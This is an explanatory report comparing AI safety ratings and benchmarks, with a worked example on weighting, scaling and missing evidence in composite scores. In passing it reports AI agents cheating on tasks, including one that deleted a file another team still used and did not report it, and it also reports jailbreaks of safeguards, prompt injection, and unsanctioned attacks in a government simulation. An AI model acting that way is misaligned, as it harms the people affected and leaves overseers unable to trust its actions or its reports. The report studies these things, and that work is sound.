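HELM Safety combines five tests, including refusals of harmful requests and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers areas including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The last set includes tests of lying under pressure and resistance to attacks on AI agents.

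Alibaba's model scores best on HELM Safety, Z.ai's on AIR-Bench and Anthropic's on the other two benchmarks. Only Mistral's model ranks the same on all four, in last place. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of them, so its D− in this domain must rest on other evidence. One reviewer pointed to a New Mexico jury's verdict that Meta had misled consumers about child safety, which brought penalties of $375 million.

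Gemini's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its score of zero on the bias test. Including it, as the other models' averages include their bias scores, would lower the average to 0.70. The test is scored by exact match, so the zero probably reflects the format of Gemini's answers rather than extreme bias, and leaving it out is defensible. But Mistral's average includes its very low bias score of 0.14, and would have been 0.81 rather than 0.67 without it. Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be wrong, because the four category scores it summarises range from 0.81 to 0.85.

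The AI Safety Index defines the score on one of the Center for AI Safety's tests as the rate at which models refuse hazardous virology questions, but it counts low scores as good. The scores therefore probably show how often models failed to refuse. If so, GPT-5.5 failed to refuse 84% of these questions, Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 42%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused none.

The benchmarks are also much easier to pass than an AISI safeguard test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 on HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety that tests resistance to jailbreaks, but AISI's experts got past the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. Both results can be true because a fixed benchmark repeats prepared requests, while skilled attackers keep changing their approach until something works. But a reviewer who saw only the 0.99 would think the safeguards were stronger than they were. The Future of Life Institute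 recommends treating benchmark results as a floor, and one reviewer described passing them as basic functionality.

### Criticisms and replies

The institute lists many of the index's weaknesses. It cannot verify what companies tell it, and it assumes that their official reports are true. News reports and outside benchmarks give some protection against false claims, and a company that lied in a system card would risk a scandal and, in some American states, legal trouble. Companies are more likely to give a true but selective account. When OpenAI chooses which parts of an outside test to include in its system card, the institute's sheet reflects the same selection.

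The institute's summaries also contain mistakes. The summary of Meta's progress says its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, cover catastrophic risks, but the detailed sheet says the programme for Meta AI covers only privacy and security problems. Another sheet prints survey answers about emergency planning in the row for Alibaba Cloud, which never returned the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which the institute praises for its incident response. It is safer to check any single entry against the company's own document before relying on it.

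A more serious problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, but with equal weights it could add only about 0.07 to the overall score. The survey has a larger effect by giving reviewers something to credit where public information is missing. Careful companies are probably also more willing to answer, so the pattern does not prove that the index measures openness rather than safety. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also had reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of children on a large scale.

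There is still a reasonable case for rewarding disclosure. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a safety practice that it keeps secret, and a rater who assumed the best about silent companies would encourage silence. But rewarding disclosure makes the index less informative about some important matters. For example, the institute couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish this information. Frank answers also don't always earn a better grade. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, and it received the same F in Risk Assessment as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had told the institute nothing.

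Reviewers also interpret the same evidence differently. When little was known about how a company treated whistleblowers, some reviewers found nothing to grade, while others gave credit because no retaliation had been reported. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral all pursue defence work. Part of the case against Anthropic was a report linking its Claude model to an American strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link, and the military's investigation was still under way. A reviewer may have had good reasons to treat the report as serious, but the other companies' defence contracts deserved the same scrutiny.

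Fixed weights would make the grades more consistent, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and they would suit some companies better than others. Expert reviewers can consider details that a formula misses, such as whether an outside tester was truly independent. The institute could keep using expert judgement and still show how much reviewers disagreed by publishing the lowest and highest grade in each domain, without reviewers' names.

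The reviewers' own views probably matter most in Existential Safety, where no company scored above a D+. In statements the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of credible safety plans scandalous, and Russell accuses them of planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and strong views are not a conflict, but a panel less worried about catastrophe might have given more credit for the same research. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Companies that think a ban is bad policy are unlikely to endorse it, however carefully they test their models.

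Mistral objects that the framework does not suit open models. The objection has some merit, because several indicators assume that the company controls how people use its model. One of them measures whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, and any company that publishes its weights is likely to score badly on it. But the low scores reflect a real risk, as AISI's tests of open-weight models showed. The index also gives open models some credit under privacy, since customers can run them on their own computers.

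Most of the evidence behind Mistral's failing grades has little to do with openness. The company has published no safety framework of its own, and the institute found no public evidence that it tested Large 3 for dangerous capabilities or let outsiders do so before release. A company can take all of these steps and still publish a model's weights. OpenAI, for instance, tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them.

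### Grades for models that companies have replaced

The index based its grades partly on Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Google DeepMind. By the autumn of 2026, these companies had newer leading models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Within the same edition, the evidence on xAI covers three versions of Grok, with the risk assessment based on Grok 4.1, the privacy evidence on Grok 4.2 and the benchmarks on Grok 4.3.

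The grades were still of some use after the next model appeared, because a company's practices usually last longer than its models. Evidence on company structure or whistleblower policies stays current much longer than the benchmark scores and most of the Risk Assessment sheets, which describe particular models. A buyer considering GPT-6 Astra could still learn something from OpenAI's C in Governance, but would need newer evidence on testing.

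The June deadline also excluded events that would probably have affected the grades, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, the AISI test in which models acted against real targets, and AISI's September findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. Reviewers could consider them in a later edition, but AISI's tests of behaviour would be hard to fit into the index because it has no indicator for how a model acts when it works alone in a government evaluation.

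The institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. If it keeps to this schedule, it will publish a winter edition around December 2026, so readers using the summer grades after that may need to check for newer ones.

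## How other ratings choose and weigh their evidence

In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. A year later the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. The companies may have changed in the meantime, but the two organisations also rated different things. SaferAI scored a single document from each company, while the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade 37 kinds of evidence for its AI Safety Index. Other raters count companies' disclosures or test their models.

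### Scoring what companies publish

SaferAI rates frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and lawmakers increasingly base reporting rules on them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a supplier.

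On each of SaferAI's criteria, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% means exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI's standard is demanding. It compared the frameworks with texts such as the EU's Code of Practice and the G7's Hiroshima Process for AI developers, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework in 2026, a better grade than its 34% from SaferAI would suggest.

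The criteria are nested, and each level has its own weights. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores of this kind for five companies. The table shows risk identification, a main area that makes up 25% of the total. The third row is calculated from the others.

| Part of risk identification | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 30% | 30% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
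| Search for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rest of the area | 40% | about 40% | about 36% | about 25% | about 70% | about 0% |
| Whole area | | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |

Meta scored lower than three of its rivals on known risks and zero on unknown ones, but it came first in the area because of its score on the rest of the area, which counted for 40%. If known risks had counted for 60% and the rest of the area for 20%, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have beaten Meta. Readers who disagree with the weights can do this calculation in a minute, but they can't do it for the AI Safety Index because the grades behind it are confidential.

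Small items have almost no effect on the total score in a scheme like this. How well a framework covers the risks described in research counts for 5% of the total (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50). The expertise of outside testers who look for unknown risks counts for only about 0.5% (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33).

A company can earn credit if its framework commits it to outside tests, but the results of those tests don't affect the score. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 therefore could not have lowered OpenAI's score. A company could also raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its practices. The rewriting would still have some value, because regulators and journalists can hold the company to a written commitment.

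Meta's SaferAI score rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, but some of that gain may come from a change in SaferAI's method. Its first system, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, graded companies out of five, where a score above four meant "strong" risk management.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much companies disclose about their models and business. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies, so all indicators count equally, and missing information earns nothing. Because the index measures disclosure, a company can get full marks for describing a poor practice clearly.

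In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and xAI 14. The average fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, though the researchers had also added indicators and companies.

OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart on the Stanford index, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a B− and DeepSeek a D− for information sharing. The results probably differ because the two indexes cover different topics. The Stanford index has many questions on training data and computing power, where the large American companies disclose little. The AI Safety Index includes voluntary commitments, incident reporting and a safety survey that DeepSeek did not answer.

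### Scoring models on tests

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard rates individual models on benchmarks and doesn't assess their developers' conduct. It combines several safety tests into one score, where lower is better. Of the eight models in the AI Safety Index's evidence, xAI's Grok 4.3 ranked third on this score, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index nevertheless gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C, and it counted conduct against xAI that the dashboard doesn't test.

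A single test can strongly affect such a combined figure. In a plain average of six tests, the apparent 42-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on virology questions would alone add seven points, nearly the whole 7.5-point gap between the two models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids this problem by publishing each benchmark's results separately. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The benchmarks cover misuse, safeguard strength and agent behaviour. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

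The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

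OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is uncertain whether it cheats less often than Gemini 4 Neon, but its difference from Grok 4.7 is too large to be plausibly explained by error.

These rates describe individual models better than they describe companies. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's results differ even more from one benchmark to another. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that one Google model came last on reward hacking while another came first at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The four open-weight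 models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the claim in Whitehead's headline that open models fared worst does not hold for reward hacking.

For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The figures are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. AISI measures the hours that experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a determined attacker would face, but Gray Swan's measure is much easier to repeat on 54 models.

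On 27 July 2026 NIST also unveiled a standing government platform for grading models, the AI Technology Evaluation. It uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data has the same advantage as Gray Swan's private questions and the same drawback, which is that outsiders can't inspect it. A performance grade also differs from a safety grade, since a model can do a job well and still help a criminal. But if NIST publishes grades for named American models, it will fill part of the gap left by CAISI, which has published model reports only on Chinese ones.

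### Who does the scoring and who pays

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies it rates in public. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It also releases its results for anyone to examine and reuse. These measures help, but readers still can't check a result by rerunning the test on the private questions.

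Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also makes some of the models that Gray Swan tests. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest for human attackers, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Gray Swan may also have a conflict of its own. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan helped make a model it tests.

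SaferAI's staff score frameworks against their own criteria. They have no model to sell, but they decide whether a framework's treatment of a subject deserves 25% or 50%. Another team might decide differently, so the percentages look more exact than the judgements they are based on.

AI Lab Watch relied most on one person's judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, chose the criteria and weights and scored the companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. One careful person may treat companies more consistently than a panel whose members change, but the project then depends on that person's time. He last updated it in September 2025, before most of the models and tests discussed here existed, so it is now only of historical interest.

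### The same developer under different rules

The table shows how four active ratings and the AI Safety Index handle evidence.

| Rating | What it rates | Evidence | Weights | If evidence is missing | Government findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Company | Documents, survey, news and benchmarks | Reviewers decide within domains; domains count equally | Each reviewer decides | Mostly as a sign of openness |
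| SaferAI | Safety framework | The framework's text | Fixed and nested | 0% | Not used |
| Transparency Index | Company's disclosures | Published or submitted information | Equal | No point | Results do not affect the score |
| Center for AI Safety | Model | Benchmark results | Combined into one figure | No score | Not used |
| Gray Swan | Model | Its own tests | No combined score | Gap in the model's report | Not used |

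Missing results in the Gray Swan tracker matter most if a reader tries to work out an overall score. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon only eight. Averaging each model's results would compare the models partly on different tests, and a model could rank higher because it had no results on the hard ones.

The next table gives results for four developers. Lower is better in the last two columns.

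| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Center for AI Safety, first half of 2026 | Gray Swan reward hacking, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 46 | 34.8 (Opus 4.7) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 35 | 42.3 (GPT-5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 41 | 57.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
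| xAI | F | 18% | 14 | 47.1 (Grok 4.3) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI comes first, second or third among the four, depending on the column. Google DeepMind ranges from second to last, and would also be last on reward hacking if the table used Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this variation arises because the columns' dates span more than a year. Anthropic is steadier, leading four of the five columns and coming second in the other. That consistency is stronger evidence than any one rating, but the columns are not fully independent, because the AI Safety Index uses the Center for AI Safety's results and takes its framework indicators from SaferAI's scheme.

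A government test can change the order again. In AISI's July study of cheating on hacking tasks, both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. On Gray Swan's everyday tasks, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less often than Anthropic's. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither result refutes the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate on everyday tasks also offers little reassurance about how it would behave in hacking work, because its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, made unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulation.

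### Repeatable scores and expert judgement

A fixed rule applied to narrow evidence produces a score that others can check. Readers can recalculate Meta's 33% for risk identification or count the Transparency Index's points, and pinpoint any errors they find. The rule also treats every company alike, at least on paper. People still have to choose what it covers, and those choices often matter more than the arithmetic.

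Companies can also more easily raise their scores on narrow ratings without becoming safer. A company that knows the criteria can add a paragraph to its framework, and a company tested on a public benchmark can train its model to refuse those questions. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which makes that kind of training harder.

Expert reviewers can consider things that no rule anticipated, such as a company's silence after an incident, but another panel might give the same evidence a different grade.

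Government findings exist for only a few companies, so they are hard to use in a rating based on a fixed formula, which needs comparable results for every company it ranks. An expert can use a finding about only one company, but has to guess what the same test would have found at the others.

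## A worked example of combining government findings with other evidence

A rater who uses government test results in a fixed formula must decide how to score companies with no public result. That decision can change which company ranks first, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a rater uses three scores, each from 0 to 100, to compare how well three companies' safeguards resist misuse. The self-report is the percentage of attacks that a company says its safeguards stopped in its own tests. The government score is how many of 100 attacks by government experts the safeguards stopped. The benchmark is the percentage of harmful requests that the company's model refused in a public test.

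| Company | Self-report (weight 0.2) | Government test (weight 0.5) | Benchmark (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 80 | None | 75 |
| C | None | 40 | 55 |

The rater gives the government test the most weight because skilled attackers ran it and the government doesn't profit from a good result. Company A scores:

0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 75 = 70.5

Statisticians call a score of this kind a composite indicator. The OECD and the European Commission's research centre wrote the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It deals with rankings of countries, but most of its ten steps also apply to companies.

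### The question the rating answers

The OECD advises raters to define what they want to measure before looking at what data are available. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products rewards spending as well as results.

The invented rating measures how well safeguards work, so it should be based on outputs, such as the number of attacks they stop. A company letting a government test its model is an input, so it should earn no points. A rating of openness could reasonably give points for it.

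### Putting results on one scale

All three scores run from 0 to 100, but a point is harder to earn against skilled attackers than on a fixed benchmark. Company A's 75 on the benchmark and 60 on the government test are therefore compatible.

Many results come in other units, such as the ten minutes and roughly seven hours that AISI's experts needed to break two models' biological safeguards. If ten hours earned full marks and points rose steadily with time, the two models would score 2 and 70. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, uses a logarithmic formula for counts, so that very large values don't dominate:

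score = 100 × log(1 + c) / log(1 + r)

Here c is the count and r is the value that earns full marks. If a rater applied this formula to AISI's times in minutes, the scores would be 37 and 94. In hours, they would be 6 and 87, because adding 1 matters more when the numbers are small. The steady scale seems better for safeguards, since 37 is far too high a score for protection that fails in ten minutes.

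Raters also need a scale for written evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one with steps of 10 points near the ends and 25 points in the middle. The small steps help raters distinguish a framework that barely mentions a subject from one that ignores it.

Raters can also score companies relative to each other. The "min-max" method gives the lowest company 0 and the highest 100 on each item. In the example, Company A would get 100 on everything and Company C would get 0. Company B would get 0 for its self-report and 100 on the benchmark, which average 60 with the rater's weights. On the original scale, Company B's weighted average is 77, which is higher than Company A's. The min-max method turns a 10-point difference between two self-reports into a 100-point difference.

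Relative scores also don't show whether the best company is any good. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2022) illustrates this with the US government's star ratings for hospitals. An emergency visit of 151 minutes was exactly average, so it scored 0 on the official scale, which runs from about −3 to +3. On the paper's alternative scale, which reflects how much harm a delay does, the same visit scored 99 out of 100. A fixed scale suits safeguards better, because a company's safeguards can be better than all its rivals' and still be easy to attack.

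### Choosing the weights

The OECD describes weights as value judgements, and this applies to equal weights too. One way to set weights is to have each expert divide a budget of points among the items, which works for up to about 10 or 12 items.

In a weighted average, the weights also determine how far one result can make up for another. With the example's weights, a company can offset a 10-point loss on the government test by reporting a score 25 points higher on its own tests. Anyone who finds that unacceptable would need different weights or a method other than averaging.

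A geometric average makes weak scores harder to offset. The rater raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Company A's total falls only slightly, from 70.5 to 69.6, because its scores are fairly even. But a single zero makes the total zero, so Companies B and C would both score 0 if the rater counted missing evidence as zero.

A weight also doesn't determine how much an item affects the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, they account for 78% of the variation in the totals. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, but its own assumptions give 11%.)

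In the invented rating, the two self-reports differ by 10 points, which changes the total by only 2, while the two government scores differ by 20 points, which changes the total by 10. If every company reported 95% in its own tests, the self-reports would have no effect on the ranking at any weight below 100%.

### Rules for missing evidence

Company B has no government score and Company C has no self-report. The table shows their totals under four rules.

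| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the missing item's weight over the rest | 70.5 | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Count the missing item as zero | 70.5 | 38.5 | 36.5 |
| Assume A's 30-point gap between self-report and government test | 70.5 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| Give the missing item full marks | 70.5 | 88.5 | 56.5 |

Spreading the weight puts Company B ahead of Company A, although B's self-report is lower and their benchmark scores are equal. B ranks higher only because it has no government result to lower its average. If raters used this rule, a company could raise its score by refusing a test it expected to do badly on.

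Hospital ratings may have had this problem. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) reports that the US star ratings averaged whatever results a hospital had, and that hospitals with results in more areas got systematically worse ratings. In 2015, 87% of specialist hospitals, which report fewer measures, received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from the method and how much from real differences in care.

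Counting the missing test as zero treats Company B as if its safeguards had failed against all 100 attacks. A zero is fairer when the company controls the evidence, as when SaferAI scores a company's safety framework, or in the case of Company C, which could have published its own test results. Company B cannot make a government test its model. A low score would be easier to defend if B had refused access, but outsiders often don't know whether a company refused.

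The assumed gap, which is based on a single other company, gives Company B a government score of 50. The benchmark provides slightly better evidence, because Companies A and C both scored 15 points lower on the government test than on the benchmark. If B also scored 15 points lower, its government score would be 60 and its total 68.5, still below A's. But two companies are too few for a reliable estimate. The assumed gap also credits Company C with a self-reported score of 70, although C never reported one.

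Most methods for estimating missing results assume that the gaps are random, at least among otherwise similar cases. The OECD's example of how this can fail is household income, which rich people may be less likely to report. Similarly, a government may skip a model because it looks harmless, or a company may keep testers away because its safeguards are weak. An estimate for Company B would probably be too low in the first case and too high in the second, and no statistical test can show which applies. Some gaps have practical causes, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that benchmark results are often missing because running the model costs too much.

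Researchers who compare computational methods have no agreed rule for missing results either, according to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021). The paper suggests a compromise in which the penalty grows with the share of results that are missing. If we adapt this rule to the example, Company B lacks half of its evidence by weight, so its missing test would get half of its 77-point average, bringing its total to 57.8. This penalty discourages companies from withholding results but doesn't treat every gap as a complete failure.

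A rater can also calculate that Company B would need a government score above 64 to overtake Company A, which means a gap of less than 16 points between its self-report and the government test. Company A's gap was 30 points, and readers can judge whether B's is likely to be that much smaller.

Mushkani publishes a range rather than choosing one rule. The lower end counts unknown items as zero, and the upper end gives them full marks. Mushkani also reports coverage, the share of items with evidence. If coverage is measured by weight, Company B would score between 38.5 and 88.5 with 50% coverage, and Company C between 36.5 and 56.5 with 80% coverage. Company A scores higher than C even at the top of C's range, but whether it scores higher than B is unknown.

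Median coverage was only about 18% in Mushkani's trial of an index that measures how much influence AI companies give the people they affect. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lower end of the range and set a minimum for coverage. That is a sensible precaution for a hospital choosing a supplier, but a public ranking based on the lower end would penalise companies for tests that governments never ran.

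### Counting the same test twice

Suppose Company A's system card includes the government's result of 60 alongside the company's own result of 90. A careless rater might average the two and enter 75 as the self-report. Company A's total would fall from 70.5 to 67.5, and the government test would count for 60% of the total instead of 50%. If the company had left the government's result out of its card, it would have kept the three points. This mistake penalizes companies for publishing government results that are worse than their own and can reward them for publishing better ones.

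A rater can avoid double counting by recording who ran each test, on which model version and when, and then counting each test once under whoever ran it. A result that CAISI and AISI publish jointly also counts as one test, even if both institutes announce it. Identical figures or test names in two columns suggest that the rater has counted something twice.

Less obvious overlap can also distort a rating. Suppose the dean in Paruolo and colleagues' example corrects for the different variances, but teaching and administration scores tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.7. Each of those scores is then about three times as closely related to the total as publications are, even though all three have equal weight.

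But a correlation doesn't prove that a rater has counted something twice. The OECD gives the example of two measures of online business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, yet they may describe different aspects of online business. If a company and a government attack the same safeguards separately and both find them weak, the second result is useful confirmation, and giving it less weight would discard evidence.

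### Old models and other products

Suppose Company A releases a new model, and the government's score of 60 applies to the old one. The rater could adjust for this in two ways that both sound reasonable but move A's total in opposite directions. Halving the weight of the old result would raise the total to 74.0, because that result was A's worst. Keeping the weight but giving half credit for old evidence would cut the total to 55.5.

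Halving the weight also lets companies reduce the effect of a bad result by releasing a new model. Half credit penalises a company because the government hasn't tested again. It is usually better to leave the old score unchanged, print the model's name and test date beside it, and widen the range of uncertainty. If the company shows that it has fixed the weakness, the rater can say so without inventing a new government score.

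The rating so far covers only one model from each company. Suppose Company A also sells an older model that scores 40 and accounts for a fifth of its customers' use. Mushkani's index combines a company's products by plain average, which would give Company A 55.3. An average weighted by use gives 64.4, which better describes the protection in a typical conversation.

Neither average describes the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose the model with the lower score. If the older model is capable enough to give dangerous help, its score of 40 is the most relevant. If not, the rater can leave it out. The rater also needs to check how far each piece of evidence applies. Mushkani applies a document to all of a company's products only if it explicitly covers them, and the same caution makes sense for government tests.

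### Changing the weights and the margin of error

The OECD recommends recalculating a composite indicator with different weights, scales and rules for missing data. The table shows the results with different weights. "Spread", "zero" and "gap" are the rules for missing evidence.

| Weights: self-report, government, benchmark | A | B, spread | B, zero | B, gap | C, spread | C, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
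| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 38.5 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 36.5 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 31.0 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 46.0 | 66.0 | 47.5 | 38.0 |
| Equal | 75.0 | 77.5 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 47.5 | 31.7 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 49.0 | 24.5 |

In this example, the rule for missing evidence matters more than the weights. If the rater counts the missing test as zero or assumes B has the same gap as A, Company B cannot rank ahead of Company A under any weights, because A does at least as well on every item. If the rater instead spreads the missing test's weight over the other items, B stays ahead of A until the self-report counts for about half of the total. Company B also falls behind Company C if missing items count as zero and the government test has a weight of 0.6.

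Small changes in weights are an easy test for a ranking to pass. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and shifting its two largest weights by five percentage points hardly changed the order. Moving five points of weight from the benchmark to the government test would likewise lower Company A's total by only 0.75. But the paper also reports results with equal weights and with a geometric average, and the top two and bottom two places stayed the same in both.

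Ranks in the middle of a table are often less stable. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), another ranking of countries, found that the choice of weights and averaging method mattered most for mid-table countries. Barclay and colleagues ran a tougher test on the star ratings of 3,339 US hospitals. Changing only the scale altered 55% of the ratings, and using equal weights altered 25%. In 10,000 simulations that varied the scale, the grouping of measures and the weights together, an average of 52% of hospitals changed rating. But 79% of hospitals with four or five stars stayed within those two categories, so the larger differences were fairly reliable.

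The government score also has a margin of error. If the 100 attacks were independent, Company A's 60 successes would give a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, which would put its total between about 65 and 75. Company C's total, with the weight of its missing evidence spread over the rest, would be between about 39 and 52, so Company A is clearly ahead.

With six successes in ten attacks, A's total would range from 54 to 84. With four in ten, C's would range from 28 to 67. These ranges overlap, so the test would no longer clearly separate the two companies. They also account only for chance, not for a government team trying harder against one company than the other.

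An error in A's government score would also affect any estimate for B based on A's gap. If A's true score were 50 rather than 60, A's gap would be 40 points. A's total would fall to 65.5 and B's to 58.5, so A would still lead by seven points.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Some raters treat highly capable models as unsafe. Suppose the rater replaces the benchmark with a hacking test and gives more points for lower scores. Company A's model solves 80% of the exercises and gets 20 points, while Company C's solves 30% and gets 70. If the rater spreads the weight of C's missing score over its other scores, A's lead over C shrinks from 25 points to less than three, although neither company's safeguards have changed.

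To spot this error, the rater can check whether the safety ranking is roughly the reverse of the capability ranking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one score, ranked the models by it, and compared that ranking with the rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For tests of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, where knowing less earned a higher score, the correlations ranged from −81% to −88%. For three sets of jailbreak attacks, the correlations were weaker, from −28% to −43%, so those tests were better measures of the safeguards themselves.

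The opposite error also occurs. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment, had a 79% correlation with capability. A company could therefore raise its score just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such a gain as progress on safety. The models they tested are now old, so a rater should repeat the check with current ones.

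Another error is to reward a company for being tested, regardless of the result. If the rater gave 100 points for any government test and zero for no test, Company C would score 83.1 and Company B 38.5, even though C's safeguards failed against 60 of the 100 attacks. The rater can check for this error by replacing C's result with the worst possible one. If the total stays at 83.1, the rater is giving credit for access to the model and ignoring the finding.

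A rater can also penalise a company that no government chose to test. Companies A and B have the same benchmark score and differ by only 10 points in their self-reports. Counting the missing test as zero puts them 32 points apart, and 30 of those points come from that zero. In a larger rating, this error may show up as a wide gap between tested and untested companies with otherwise similar results. CAISI has published separate reports only on Chinese models, so counting a missing CAISI report as zero would penalise American companies for their own government's choices.

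### A single grade or a profile

The OECD describes a long dispute over whether to combine separate indicators into one overall figure. Supporters argue that a single figure captures something real and attracts attention from the press and policymakers. Opponents object that the weights are arbitrary. The political scientist Schmitter, in *International Ratings and Rankings*, mocks the single figure as a miracle drug, "Indexene", that makes complicated subjects look like hard science.

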